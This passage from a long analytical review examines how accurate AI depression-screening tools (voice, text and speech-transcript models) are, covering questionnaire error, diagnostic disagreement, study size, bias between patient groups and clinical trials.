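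The same pull also shrinks real changes. Under the same assumption, each extra point on the questionnaire raises the estimate by only 0.45 points on average, so a patient who gets 5 points worse would appear to get about 2 points worse. An alert set at an estimated rise of 5 points would catch about 28% of these patients and fewer than half of those who got 10 points worse. It would also flag 15% of patients who hadn't changed. Lowering the alert to about 2 points would catch half of the patients who worsened by 5 points, but would wrongly flag about a third of the unchanged ones.

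These figures also assume that a change within one patient affects the estimate as much as an equal difference between two patients. That assumption may be wrong, though one method's estimates for the simulated clients also fell by much less than the clients actually improved.

Tieleman and colleagues report AUCs above 0.80 at every PHQ-9 threshold from 3 to 24, which measure how well their model ranks different people. A model could rank people well by picking up lasting differences between them, such as a long history of depression, and still miss a bad month. The researchers argue at one point that these AUCs mean their model could track changes within a user, but elsewhere they say it needs testing against such changes before anyone relies on it for alerts.

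PHQ-9 scores also vary when a patient's depression hasn't changed. When Kroenke and colleagues repeated the questionnaire by telephone within two days, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.84. If that also holds for people like the Ash users, whose scores had a standard deviation of 6.4 points, each score has a typical error of about 2.5 points, and one unchanged patient in six would appear to change by 5 points or more. An estimator whose errors had a correlation of 0.7 would therefore be nearly as consistent as the questionnaire it replaces, although it could still understate real change. The questionnaire could also account for about a quarter of the variance in the Ash model's measured error.

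### Errors in the questionnaire

A tool tested against the PHQ-9 has a second source of error when the clinic wants to know who has major depression, because the PHQ-9 itself misclassifies some people. According to Negeri and colleagues, a PHQ-9 cutoff of 10 has a sensitivity and specificity of 85% each against semi-structured interviews. Combining these figures with the Kintsugi tool's requires assuming that, among people on the same side of the PHQ-9 cutoff, the tool is equally likely to flag those with and without major depression.

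Of 100 people with major depression, the PHQ-9 puts 85 above the cutoff. The tool flags 71.3% of those 85, or about 61, and 26.5% of the other 15, or about 4, so its sensitivity against the interview is about 65%. The same calculation for 100 people without major depression gives a specificity of about 67%. In the clinic with 86 cases per 1,000 people, these figures lower the PPV from 20% to 15%. Unlike in the earlier calculation, the 8.6% prevalence and the accuracy figures both refer to major depression.

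The assumption is probably somewhat harsh on the tool. People with major depression tend to score well above 10, and a tool that detects severity should flag them more often than people who score 11 because they are tired or physically ill. But the tool could do worse than 65% and 67% if it responds mainly to tiredness or illness. Its errors can also depend on what the questionnaire asks about, as in the pregnancy study by Wiley and colleagues.

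Raising the cutoff does not reliably correct the questionnaire's estimate of how many people have major depression. Levis and colleagues found that, overall, a cutoff of 14 brought the share of people above it closest to the share with major depression. In individual studies, however, the two shares still differed by 4.8 percentage points on average, and they concluded that the studies varied too much for a statistical correction.

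Across cutoffs, the PHQ-9's sensitivity was typically 21 percentage points lower against fully structured interviews than against semi-structured ones. If the gap is that large at a cutoff of 10, the Kintsugi tool's sensitivity would appear to be about 55% against fully structured interviews, instead of 65%. The pooled studies also excluded people recruited from psychiatric settings or because they already had depressive symptoms, so the 85% figures may not hold for patients in therapy.

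### Disagreement between interviewers

Interviewers also disagree with each other, and Kintsugi cited this disagreement to argue for a lower standard. In the slides for the FDA, Chang put the lower bound for a perfect model at 75%, next to the unexplained kappa of 0.28.

That kappa almost certainly comes from the field trials of the DSM-5, the current edition of the American diagnostic manual. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports a pooled kappa of 0.28 for major depression, ranging from 0.13 to 0.42 across four sites. Two clinicians separately interviewed each patient without knowing any earlier diagnosis. According to *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part III*, the interviews were between four hours and two weeks apart. The clinicians interviewed patients in their usual way, rather than with the SCID, and then filled in a computerised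 symptom checklist. The organisers deliberately included patients with several disorders or an unclear clinical presentation, whom earlier trials had often excluded.

Structured interviews produce much better agreement. In *Absolutist word usage in spoken language as a marker of depression*, a second rater watched a tenth of the recorded SCID-5 interviews, and the kappa for major depression was 0.84. This is an easier test, since both raters judged the same answers. *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders* describes a harder one, in which 60 people had the DIA-X-5 interview twice, about nine days apart, with interviewers who didn't know the first result. The two results matched for 54 of the 60 on whether they had ever had major depression, and the reported kappa was 0.77.

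Chang's argument depends on which kappa is used. Suppose that half the patients are depressed and that two clinicians are each right 76.5% of the time, with unrelated errors. Both are right about 58.5% of patients and both are wrong about 5.5%, so they agree on 64%. Chance alone would give 50% agreement. Kappa is the share of the remaining 50 points that they achieve, which is 14 out of 50, or 0.28. A tool that was always right would match either clinician only 76.5% of the time, which may be how Chang arrived at 75%. But with a kappa of 0.77, the same tool would match either clinician about 94% of the time. Disagreement between clinicians is a good reason not to demand 100% accuracy, but it doesn't justify a target of 75% against a structured interview.

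*Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* (Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues, 2026) gave 1,038 doctors identical written cases. Two doctors chose the same diagnosis only about 55% of the time, so the disagreement can't all come from patients giving different answers on different days. The doctors did much better on the one case of depression, which 88% diagnosed as intended, but a written case designed to meet the criteria is clearer than most patients.

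### How many patients a study needs

Suppose a developer believes that a tool's true sensitivity is 80% and wants the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be at least 75%. The margin of error can then be no more than 5 percentage points. By the usual approximation, the study needs 1.96² × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.05², or 246, patients with depression. If 8.6% of patients are depressed, the developer has to recruit about 2,900 patients to find that many.

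Even with 246 cases, the study has only about a 50% chance of success. The lower bound reaches 75% only if the measured sensitivity is at least 80%, and the measurement will fall below that by chance about half the time. An 80% chance of success takes at least 500 cases. If the developer counts only people who get a yes or a no, the study needs more cases to make up for indeterminate results.

| Chance of meeting the target | Cases with a result | Recruits if everyone gets a result | Recruits if 20% are indeterminate | Recruits if 35% are indeterminate |
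|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 50% | 246 | 2,900 | 3,600 | 4,400 |
| About 80% | 500 | 5,800 | 7,300 | 9,000 |

Specificity is much easier to measure because most people aren't depressed. Among 2,900 recruits, the margin of error for a specificity of 75% would be less than 2 percentage points.

These numbers help explain why developers prefer groups in which many people are depressed. If Kintsugi had recruited all 1,000 people for its pivotal study and only 8.6% had been depressed, there would have been 86 cases, and the tool would have had to flag about 79% of them to meet the company's target of a 70% lower bound. In a group that is half depressed, 500 people would provide about 250 cases. But such a group may be an easier test for the tool than a clinic's patients would be.

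Another way to save money is to interview only some of the participants. Negeri and colleagues describe studies in which everyone who screened positive had a diagnostic interview but only a random sample of the others did. The researchers then weighted the sampled people to represent those they hadn't interviewed. An estimator study could do the same, but each missed case in the sample would count as several people, so a few missed cases could change the measured sensitivity a lot.

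### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

Even precise estimates of sensitivity and specificity don't determine where a clinic should set the threshold. Lowering it finds more cases but causes more false alarms, so the clinic has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to find one more case. If it would accept nine, it should assess anyone with at least a 10% chance of depression, because ten people with a 10% chance include, on average, one case and nine false alarms. In general, the threshold probability is the harm of a false alarm divided by the sum of the harms of a false alarm and a miss.

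Decision-curve analysis uses this exchange rate to compare using a tool with assessing everyone or assessing no one. The net benefit is the number of cases found minus a penalty for false alarms. The penalty is the number of false alarms divided by the number the clinic would accept per case. The table uses the clinic of 1,000 people, with 61 cases found and 242 false alarms.

| False alarms accepted per case found | Threshold probability | Net benefit of using the tool | Net benefit of assessing everyone |
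|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | −60 | −371 |
| 9 | 10% | 34 | −16 |
| 19 | 5% | 49 | 38 |
| 39 | 2.5% | 55 | 63 |

Assessing no one always has a net benefit of zero. A clinic that would accept only two false alarms per case should therefore assess no one, while one that would accept 39 should assess everyone. The tool is the best option only for clinics that would accept between about 4 and 27. If its accuracy against an interview is really 65% and 67%, that range narrows to between about 5.5 and 20. A decision curve plots these net benefits across the range of thresholds.

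The result is quite different in a group where most people are depressed. A third of the Ash users whom the model placed below the cutoff had scored 10 or more on the questionnaire, so the model correctly reassured two users for every case it missed. A service that would accept more than two false alarms to avoid one miss would do better to treat every user as possibly depressed than to rely on the model. Most therapists would probably accept more than two if a false alarm only meant asking a few extra questions, but they might accept far fewer if it meant interrupting treatment or calling a crisis team.

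Developers have mostly set thresholds without stating this exchange rate. Tieleman and colleagues say that a miss is generally considered more harmful than a false alarm, but not by how much. Mazur and colleagues suggest that higher sensitivity might be worth pursuing, partly because many people with mild depression recover without formal treatment. But such recovery is a reason against raising sensitivity, since missing someone who would have recovered anyway does less harm. The DAM tests and the Highmark study used the threshold where sensitivity equals specificity, which also avoids deciding how much worse a miss is.

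When a tool gives a probability, its threshold works as intended only if the probability is well calibrated. The Kintsugi voice tool flagged people with an output above 0.5631, but its developers describe the output as the model's confidence and do not show that 56% of people with that value were depressed. A clinic that wanted to assess everyone with at least a 10% chance of depression couldn't tell which output to use as the threshold.

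Net benefit also counts every case found as a gain, but a patient gains only if the assessment leads to care that helps. If the waiting list for therapy is a year long, finding a case is worth less, and the clinic should accept fewer false alarms per case found. Trials of screening are needed to measure how much patients gain.

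## Studies of bias between groups of patients

The calculations so far treat a clinic's patients as a single group, but a tool with an overall sensitivity of 71% could have a sensitivity of 80% in one group of patients and 60% in another. Researchers can check for such differences by calculating a tool's accuracy separately for men and women, for different ages, or for speakers of different languages. Few do, and those who do often have too few people in each group to get a clear answer.

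### What equal accuracy means

A tool may have lower sensitivity in one group than in another, so that it misses a larger share of the depressed people in that group. It may have a higher false-alarm rate in one group, flagging a larger share of the people who are not depressed. Or its calibration may differ, so that the same score corresponds to different levels of depression in different groups. If women with an estimated PHQ-9 score of 12 average 12 on the questionnaire, but men with that estimate average 15, a therapist who reads the two estimates the same way will underrate the men's depression. When a tool gives only a yes or a no, the nearest equivalent of calibration is the PPV.

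If depression is more common in one group than another, an imperfect tool generally can't perform equally well for both on all of these measures. *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* (Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues, 2025) cites World Health Organization estimates that about 6% of women and 4% of men have depression. Suppose a tool detects 70% of people with depression and wrongly flags 25% of people without it, whatever their sex.

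| | 1,000 women | 1,000 men |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 60 | 40 |
| Depressed and flagged | 42 | 28 |
| Not depressed but flagged | 235 | 240 |
| Share of flagged people who are depressed | 15% | 10% |

The error rates are identical, but a flagged man is less likely to be depressed than a flagged woman. When error rates are equal, a flag multiplies the odds of depression by the same number in both groups, so groups that start with different odds end with different odds unless the tool never raises a false alarm. To raise the men's PPV to 15% while still finding 28 depressed men, the tool could wrongly flag only 157 men, a false-alarm rate of 16%, which would make the two groups' false-alarm rates unequal.

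Anyone who calls a tool unbiased therefore has to say by which measure. For screening, sensitivity probably matters most, because a person the tool misses gets no further assessment.

### Men and older people in the Kintsugi study

Mazur and colleagues give separate results for several groups in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, their study of volunteers who recorded themselves at home.

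| Group | Sensitivity, % (95% interval) | Specificity, % (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 74.0 (71.4–76.5) | 68.9 (66.2–71.4) |
| Men | 59.3 (54.0–64.4) | 83.9 (80.8–86.7) |
| Under 60 | 71.9 (69.5–74.2) | 71.8 (69.6–73.9) |
| 60 and over | 63.4 (54.3–71.9) | 86.8 (81.6–91.0) |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 67.4 (60.7–73.7) | 77.5 (72.8–81.8) |
| Black or African American | 72.4 (64.0–79.8) | 75.9 (69.3–81.7) |
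| Hispanic or Latine | 80.3 (72.6–86.6) | 68.6 (60.1–76.3) |
| White | 70.7 (67.7–73.5) | 72.8 (70.0–75.4) |

Among people who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 and got a yes or no from the tool, it missed 41 of every 100 men and 26 of every 100 women. The confidence intervals are far enough apart that chance is an unlikely explanation. Men got fewer false alarms, with 16 per 100 men below the cutoff compared with 31 per 100 women. Sensitivity and specificity add up to 143 percentage points for both sexes, which suggests that the tool distinguishes depressed people from others about as well in men as in women, but flags men less readily. The pattern for people aged 60 and over is similar.

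Whether this counts as bias depends on the measure. With the World Health Organization's rates of depression, the tool would find 44 of the 60 depressed women and wrongly flag 292 others, for a PPV of 13%. It would find 24 of the 40 depressed men and wrongly flag 155, for a PPV that is also 13%. Kintsugi could have truthfully advertised that a flag means the same for both sexes, and a critic could have truthfully replied that the tool misses far more of the depressed men. (The calculation is rough, because the tool's accuracy refers to a questionnaire score and the 6% and 4% do not.)

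Mazur and colleagues suggest that the model had too few men to learn from, since men made up only 27% of the training group. They also cite research suggesting that a model may learn to treat a masculine voice as a sign of not being depressed, because fewer men than women are depressed. A simpler possibility is that the men above the cutoff had milder symptoms than the women, but the paper does not give scores by sex. The researchers defend the figure for men as within the range of existing depression questionnaires, but the range they quote starts at 60%.

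When the tool gave a definite result, it was more likely to miss depression in men than in women, yet it was no more likely to give men an indeterminate result. *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool* reports in its supplement that men received 27.3% of the indeterminate results, almost exactly their share of the test group.

The racial differences are smaller and less certain. Compared with White participants, the tool had somewhat higher sensitivity for Hispanic participants and slightly better results on both measures for Black participants. But the interval for Black participants' sensitivity is 16 points wide, so the true figure could be several points below that for White participants.

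### Social vulnerability in the Highmark calls

In the Highmark study of phone calls, Karlin and colleagues measured agreement between the Ellipsis model and the PHQ-8 with a concordance coefficient, which is 1 if every estimate equals the PHQ-8 score and lower if the estimates are scattered or consistently too high or too low. In the 671 calls whose scores Ellipsis did not have, concordance was almost the same for women (0.53) and men (0.54). It was highest for members aged 65 and over (0.61), so these tools do not always perform worse for older people.

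The model performed worse for members from more disadvantaged areas. The researchers used zip codes to place each member on a four-level index built from 16 social factors, such as poverty, crowded housing and having no car.

| Social vulnerability of the area | People, withheld scores | Concordance | Average error, points | People, calls used for adjustment | Concordance | Average error, points |
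|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 150 | 0.61 | 3.83 | 279 | 0.61 | 3.76 |
| 2 | 306 | 0.54 | 4.04 | 617 | 0.57 | 3.90 |
| 3 | 162 | 0.47 | 4.18 | 335 | 0.57 | 3.98 |
| 4 (highest) | 51 | 0.44 | 4.57 | 102 | 0.46 | 4.24 |

With only 51 people in the most vulnerable group, the drop from 0.61 to 0.44 could be due to chance. But the average error rises at every step in both sets of calls, which makes that less likely. Karlin and colleagues point out that most of the low values came from groups of about 100 people or fewer. Small group size doesn't explain the concordance of 0.47 among members aged 40 to 64, the largest age group, with 344 people.

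The researchers nevertheless conclude that the model performed consistently across groups, partly because the AUC at the cutoff of 10 was the same in all of them. The tables give it as 0.81 for all eleven subgroups of the withheld calls. AUCs calculated separately for each subgroup would almost never match that closely, especially when the subgroups' concordance differs so much, so the tables probably repeat the overall figure. Highmark also had no data on members' race or ethnicity.

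### Race and the language of depression

*Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, 2024) reports the clearest racial difference. The researchers collected Facebook posts and PHQ-9 scores from 868 Americans, half of them Black and half White, matched by age and gender. They trained one model on each group's posts, then tested both models on both groups. The table shows the correlation between the estimated and actual scores.

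| Posts used for training | Tested on White participants | Tested on Black participants |
|---|---|---|
| White participants' | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Black participants' | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Training the model on Black participants' posts made no difference, which suggests the problem was not simply that the model had never seen their writing. Models built on BERT, an older language model, showed the same pattern.

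Differences in word use explain part of the result. The more depressed White participants were, the more they used "I", "me" and "my", which many earlier studies had treated as a general sign of depression. Black participants used these words more overall, but their use did not rise with depression. Posts about feeling worthless or like an outsider were also linked to depression only among White participants. Rai and colleagues suggest that depression may not show in Black people's language, or may show in features the study did not examine, such as tone of voice.

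De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, argues that the setting is a better explanation. Facebook is public, and people who already face prejudice have good reason not to disclose mental illness there. They may speak much more freely in therapy or to a chatbot, where a model also has more text to analyze. Newer models are trained on a far wider range of writing than BERT, which was trained on books and Wikipedia. Black Americans also differ a great deal among themselves.

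These are good reasons not to apply the Facebook result directly to therapy, but they don't show that the gap would disappear there. Slingshot AI could test whether it does, since its Ash model is recent and uses long private conversations. Tieleman and colleagues cite the Facebook study and say that developers need to report accuracy for subgroups before using such models to screen populations, but their own paper doesn't report accuracy by sex, age or race.

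Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, found a different pattern in the DAIC-WOZ interviews. They trained Mental-RoBERTa, a small language model already adapted to mental health text, and it detected depression in 71% of the depressed White participants, 46% of the depressed Black participants and none of the depressed Hispanic participants. When they gave GPT-4o-mini the same task with one example interview, balanced accuracy was highest for Black participants (0.84), followed by Hispanic (0.69) and White (0.66) participants. The newer model reversed the gap between Black and White participants, which is consistent with De Freitas's argument. But the dataset has only nine depressed Black participants and three depressed Hispanic ones, so one person can change the detection rate by 11 percentage points for the Black group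 and 33 for the Hispanic group.

### Languages, accents and transcripts

Xu and Hu (2026), in *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, tested the effect of language while keeping the content the same. They had English social media posts translated into Chinese and asked two models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, to rate each version as minimal, mild, moderate or severe depression. The models underestimated severity more often in Chinese than in English.

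The same models also gave more stigmatising answers to questionnaires about mental illness when the questions were in Chinese, and Xu and Hu suggest that both results reflect attitudes in the training text. The experiment doesn't show that one result causes the other. It also used only posts written by English speakers. People who grew up speaking Chinese may describe depression more through bodily complaints, which a translated post would not capture.

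Perez-Toro and colleagues used real speech in three languages, recorded from people in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam with a history of depression. The participants talked about something they were looking forward to, and seven older language models sorted the transcripts by whether the speaker scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. The researchers conclude that the models generally did best in English, but before they balanced the data by age and sex, six of the seven did better in Spanish than in English. The answers averaged only about 30 words, so they gave the models little information.

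In tools that transcribe speech, some bias may arise before the depression model runs, because speech recognition software makes more mistakes with some speakers. Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding disparities*, tested such software on conversations between nurses and patients at home. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* reports that with Amazon's general transcription service, the median word error rate was 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients. According to *Beyond Time Saved*, all four systems in the study did worse for Black patients. The largest gaps were in emotional and social language, which is the most important language for a depression model.

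Ellipsis used Amazon's transcription service for the Highmark calls. Without data on race, Karlin and colleagues could not check whether poorer transcripts made the estimates worse for Black members. Depression may also affect the transcript, because it changes how people speak. *Interpretable Topic Modeling of Spontaneous Speech in Depression Using Large Language Models* warns that transcription errors that vary with how ill people are could create false links between language and depression. Its researchers could not check for this because they had no human transcripts for any of their four groups of participants.

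A British study of screening for cognitive decline suggests how large the effect on the final result could be. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (2026) found that the models wrongly flagged 12% to 16% of healthy people who spoke only English, but 28% to 37% of those who also spoke other languages. The models also tended to rate people with a South Yorkshire accent as more impaired than they were. Models that used the content of speech were more accurate overall but also more biased. The condition is different, but many depression tools also transcribe speech and then classify the text.

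### How bias enters after a fair test

A tool can work equally well for every group in a study and still be biased in use. One reason is that the people in the study may not represent their group. Young people and women were more likely to join the Kintsugi study, so Mazur and colleagues bought extra advertisements with pictures of men and older people, but men still made up only 28% of the test group. Men who volunteer for a study of depression may talk about their mood more openly than most men, so the sensitivity of 59% could be too high for men in general. The Highmark researchers meant to leave out calls in other languages, most of which involved an interpreter, so their results don't show how well the tool works for members who need one.

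The questionnaire may also work differently in different groups. Researchers in Nigeria note in *Finetuning Large Language Models for Automated Depression Screening in Nigerian Pidgin English* (2026) that the PHQ-9 comes from high-income countries, and that its English wording can seem unfamiliar or out of place to the people they want to reach. A study that uses the questionnaire as its reference standard cannot detect this kind of bias. Suppose that 85 of 100 depressed women score 10 or more, but only 65 of 100 depressed men do, because men admit to fewer symptoms. A tool that flags 70% of people who score 10 or more and 25% of those who score lower, in both sexes, will look fair in such a study. But it flags 63 of the depressed women and only 54 of the depressed men, a difference that only diagnostic interviews would reveal.

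Missing data can have a similar effect. Kintsugi discarded many recordings as invalid, and the paper does not show whose they were. If older phones or noisy homes cause more failures, poorer patients will get fewer results. The Ash model gives no score to users who write fewer than ten messages. A clinic that follows up only on flagged patients will miss everyone without a result, and its accuracy figures will also leave them out.

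Retraining can widen an existing gap. If a clinic used the Kintsugi tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, of whom 40 men and 60 women were depressed, the tool would miss about 16 depressed people of each sex. If the clinic later retrained the tool on its own medical records, most of the people with a recorded diagnosis would be those whom the tool had flagged and a clinician had then assessed. Unless the people it missed sought help some other way, the new training data would label them as healthy. This would mislabel 40% of the depressed men but only 26% of the depressed women. The retrained tool would therefore be more likely to classify men who sound like those it missed as healthy.

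Treatment can also bias a model that learns from patients' later outcomes. If flagged patients get therapy and improve, their records show good outcomes for people who once sounded very depressed. The model could then underestimate depression in new patients who sound the same but have had no treatment. The clinic can avoid some of this bias by assessing a random sample of all patients, including those the model did not flag, and using only that sample for retraining and testing.

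### Rebalancing and adjusted training

The most obvious remedy is to train on equal numbers of recordings from each group. Perez-Toro and colleagues tried this by discarding recordings until the age groups, the sexes or both were equally represented. In English, balancing by age raised one model's balanced accuracy from 63% to 75%. In Spanish, it lowered the accuracy of all seven models, in one case from 76% to 47%, which is no better than guessing. Each experiment tested on roughly 31 of about 208 recordings, so one recording could shift the result by about 3 points. The study doesn't show that balancing reliably helps, and discarding recordings leaves less training data.

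Developers can also keep all the data and give rare cases more weight. The Ash researchers did this for the rarer severity bands, which made the model more accurate for users in those bands but less accurate for typical users. Tieleman and colleagues report that the average error fell from 4.67 to 4.31 points when each band counted equally, but rose from 4.07 to 4.26 when each user did.

Junias and colleagues tested two changes to how Mental-RoBERTa is trained. The "worst-group loss" focuses training on whichever racial group the model currently does worst on. The "fairness-regularised loss" adds a penalty for differences between groups. The table shows the results, with specificity calculated from the published sensitivity and balanced accuracy.

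| Training | Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Black | 46% | 96% | 0.71 |
| | Hispanic | 0% | 100% | 0.50 |
| | White | 71% | 80% | 0.75 |
| Worst-group loss | Black | 74% | 71% | 0.72 |
| | Hispanic | 88% | 69% | 0.78 |
| | White | 63% | 67% | 0.65 |
| Fairness-regularised loss | Black | 98% | 15% | 0.57 |
| | Hispanic | 100% | 16% | 0.58 |
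| | White | 98% | 16% | 0.57 |

The penalty made sensitivity almost equal across groups, but only because the model flagged nearly everyone. That model is useless, yet it ranks best of the three on equal sensitivity, the only measure the researchers used to score fairness. The worst-group loss appeared to improve results for Hispanic participants, although only three of them were depressed. For White participants, it led the model to miss more of those who were depressed and wrongly flag more of those who were not, and balanced accuracy fell by 10 points. The researchers' conclusion that this method improved fairness "without substantially reducing accuracy" is therefore hard to accept for White participants.

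They also tried instructing GPT-4o-mini to treat people equally and avoid stereotypes. With one example interview in the prompt, this instruction reduced the difference in sensitivity between women and men from 7 percentage points to 3. But 63% of the women it flagged were depressed, compared with 38% of the men, so a flag was still much more likely to be correct for a woman. Neither the instruction nor extra examples consistently reduced the racial differences.

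### Separate thresholds for each group

If a tool ranks men as well as women but flags men too rarely, a clinic could use a lower threshold for men. The Kintsugi results allow a rough estimate of the effect, assuming that the tool's outputs follow bell curves of equal width for depressed and non-depressed men. Raising the men's sensitivity from 59% to the women's 74% would lower their specificity from 84% to about 72%. Among 1,000 men, 40 of them depressed, the tool would find about 6 more cases and raise about 114 more false alarms, or 19 for each extra case. The men's PPV would drop from 13% to 10%. The lower threshold makes sense only for a clinic that would accept more than 19 false alarms to find one more case.

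The objection to separate thresholds is that two patients with the same output would get different care because of their sex: a nurse would phone the man but not the woman. In the United States, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating by race, sex, age or disability. A clinic with separate thresholds would have to be ready to defend them as a correction for the tool's errors. But a single threshold also produces unequal care, since it misses 41 men out of every 100.

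The case for separate thresholds is stronger for age and sex than for race. Doctors already read many test results differently by age, and Mazur and colleagues suggest that age-specific voice tools might be more accurate. Race is a cruder category, and a single threshold for "Black patients" would cover a very varied population. Clinics would also have to ask every patient's race and decide which threshold to use for people who are of mixed background or prefer not to answer. Nor can a separate threshold fix a model that ranks people poorly within a group. The Facebook model's correlation of 0.13 for Black participants would be the same at any threshold.

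### How many people each group needs

Karlin and colleagues say that, in their experience, a group needs about 200 people for a robust estimate of a model's performance. That may be enough to estimate average error, but sensitivity is measured only on the people who are depressed. If 8.6% of a group of 200 are depressed, the group has 17 cases, and a measured sensitivity of 70% could be off by 22 percentage points in either direction.

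Comparing groups takes many more people. The table shows how many a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference in sensitivity between two groups when the average sensitivity is about 70%.

| True difference in sensitivity | Depressed people needed in each group | Recruits in each group if 8.6% are depressed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 percentage points | 145 | 1,700 |
| 10 points | 325 | 3,800 |
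| 5 points | 1,300 | 15,300 |

The width of the Kintsugi intervals implies that the test group had only about 115 to 125 people above the cutoff in each of the older, Black and Hispanic groups, too few to detect a 10-point difference reliably. If a developer recruited patients as they came and 9.4% were Black, as in that study, it would need about 40,000 recruits to reach 3,800 Black patients. Recruiting more heavily from smaller groups is much cheaper, and it does not distort sensitivity or specificity within a group as long as the researchers choose patients within each group in the same way.

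Most researchers have not collected the information needed to compare groups of patients. Of the 201 studies of language models that Bleuze reviewed, only 43 gave any demographic information about the people whose texts they used. Thirty-two reported sex or gender, and 11 reported race, ethnicity or cultural background. More than half of the 201 studies did not give the number of participants, often because the data were social media posts. The texts were in English in 153 studies, but about half of those did not state the language, so readers had to infer it from the dataset or model.

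Bleuze found that 164 of these papers discussed some issue related to bias or clinical usefulness, most often a problem with the data, such as having too few depressed people. Only five discussed whether the model worked equally well for different groups, and only some of those reported separate results for each group.

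## Trials and experiments in which people act on the score

A tool can be equally accurate for every group of patients and still not help any of them. It helps only if a therapist notices the score, believes it, changes the patient's care because of it and has a better option to offer. Accuracy studies don't measure any of these steps, so researchers need to follow patients whose therapists have acted on the score.

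### From an accurate score to recovery

Suppose 100 therapy patients are getting worse and a tool flags 72 of them. Their therapists read 80% of the alerts, which covers 58 patients, and change treatment for half of those, or 29. A suitable new treatment is available to 60% of the 29, or 17 patients, and 40% of those 17 recover because of it, so the tool has helped 7 of the original 100. These percentages are invented to show how the benefit shrinks at each step. A better tool that flagged 90 patients would help 9. If therapists changed treatment after every alert they read, the original tool would help 14.

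Clinicians can misread even a familiar score. When researchers showed nine general practitioners (GPs) a completed PHQ-9 that indicated severe symptoms, six of them underestimated the severity. A score from unfamiliar software would probably be harder to interpret.

Psychiatric News' *AI Scribes Note More Psychiatric Symptoms, Lead to Less Diagnosis* describes a 2026 study of AI scribes, which write up medical consultations automatically. Primary care notes written with the scribes recorded more psychiatric symptoms, but patients received fewer diagnoses and less treatment. The researchers suggest that clinicians may become less active when software does the documentation. The study was not randomised, so the doctors who used scribes, or their patients, may have differed in other ways.

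### Randomised trials of AI tools

Nobody appears to have published a randomised trial that compares patients' outcomes with and without a depression severity estimator, though there could be a registered trial that has not reported yet. The voice analysis studies under way have other aims. Kintsugi's pivotal study and the one in *The VOICE-DEP study protocol* are about measuring depression, not whether patients benefit. A 2026 protocol that cites the Highmark study by Karlin and colleagues describes a trial of an AI monitoring tool for relatives of people with cancer, but the trial covers only feasibility and acceptability and has no comparison group.

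The closest published trial in therapy tested a platform made by Eleos Health. The platform transcribes and summarises sessions, gives therapists feedback on their techniques, graphs patients' questionnaire scores and drafts the notes, but it does not estimate depression from speech. Sadeh-Sharvit, Del Camp and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of an Artificial Intelligence Platform for Behavioral Interventions*, compared it with ordinary therapy among 47 patients at a clinic in Missouri. Over two months, average PHQ-9 scores fell from 9.1 to 6.0 with the platform and from 8.4 to 6.7 without it.

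The researchers, some of whom worked for Eleos, conclude that therapy with the platform was more effective. The results are too weak to support this. The difference in improvement between the groups was not statistically significant, and only 16 patients in each group provided outcomes. Therapists also chose which group to join, so the more enthusiastic ones may have picked the platform. Their enthusiasm could explain why patients in the platform group attended more sessions (5.2 on average, against 3.1). Even a clear benefit would not have shown which of the platform's features was responsible.

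Trials of software for choosing antidepressants look more promising. In *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)*, Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned clinicians to use either software that predicts a patient's chance of remission on different drugs, or questionnaires and treatment guidelines alone. Remission was more common with the software, but the analysis included only 61 patients, 42 of them in the software group. HMP Global Learning Network's *Decision Tool Reduces Antidepressant Dropout* reports a larger trial of PETRUSHKA, a tool that helps clinicians choose a drug using research data and the patient's own preferences. By eight weeks, 17% of patients in the PETRUSHKA group had stopped their antidepressant, compared with 27% in usual care. By 24 weeks, depression and anxiety had also improved more in the PETRUSHKA group.

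Tools that help clinicians choose a drug have an advantage over a severity estimator, because they inform a decision the clinician already has to make. A therapist who learns that a patient's estimated score is 17 still has to decide what, if anything, to do about it.

Two planned studies link the software's output to a decision in therapy. *Study protocol for a triple-blind randomised controlled trial* describes a trial in which Swedish researchers randomised both therapists and patients to online cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) with or without a machine-learning tool. Therapists given the tool also received a manual for it. Patients fill in questionnaires every week for 12 weeks and again after a year. No results seem to have appeared. In *Comparing clinical decision-making of AI technology to a multi-professional care team*, either an AI system or a team of clinicians decides whether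 a depressed patient gets online CBT alone, with phone calls or with video calls. The researchers plan to compare patients' depression scores after 13 sessions. This design is close to letting an estimator guide care.

### Trials that fed back questionnaire scores

Trials of ordinary questionnaires are the best available guide to what an estimator could achieve. If clinicians cannot help patients by acting on a real PHQ-9 score, acting on an imperfect estimate of it is unlikely to help either, unless the estimator reaches people who skip the questionnaire or provides scores more often.

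#### Feedback after screening

In the German trial GET.FEEDBACK.GP, researchers screened 8,129 patients in the waiting rooms of 64 general practices. They enrolled people who scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 and had not recently been diagnosed with or treated for depression. Kreis, König and colleagues (2026) report in *Cost-effectiveness of targeted feedback interventions after depression screening in primary care* that staff handed out the results in closed envelopes just before the consultation. In one group only the GP got the result, in another both the GP and the patient did, and in a third neither did.

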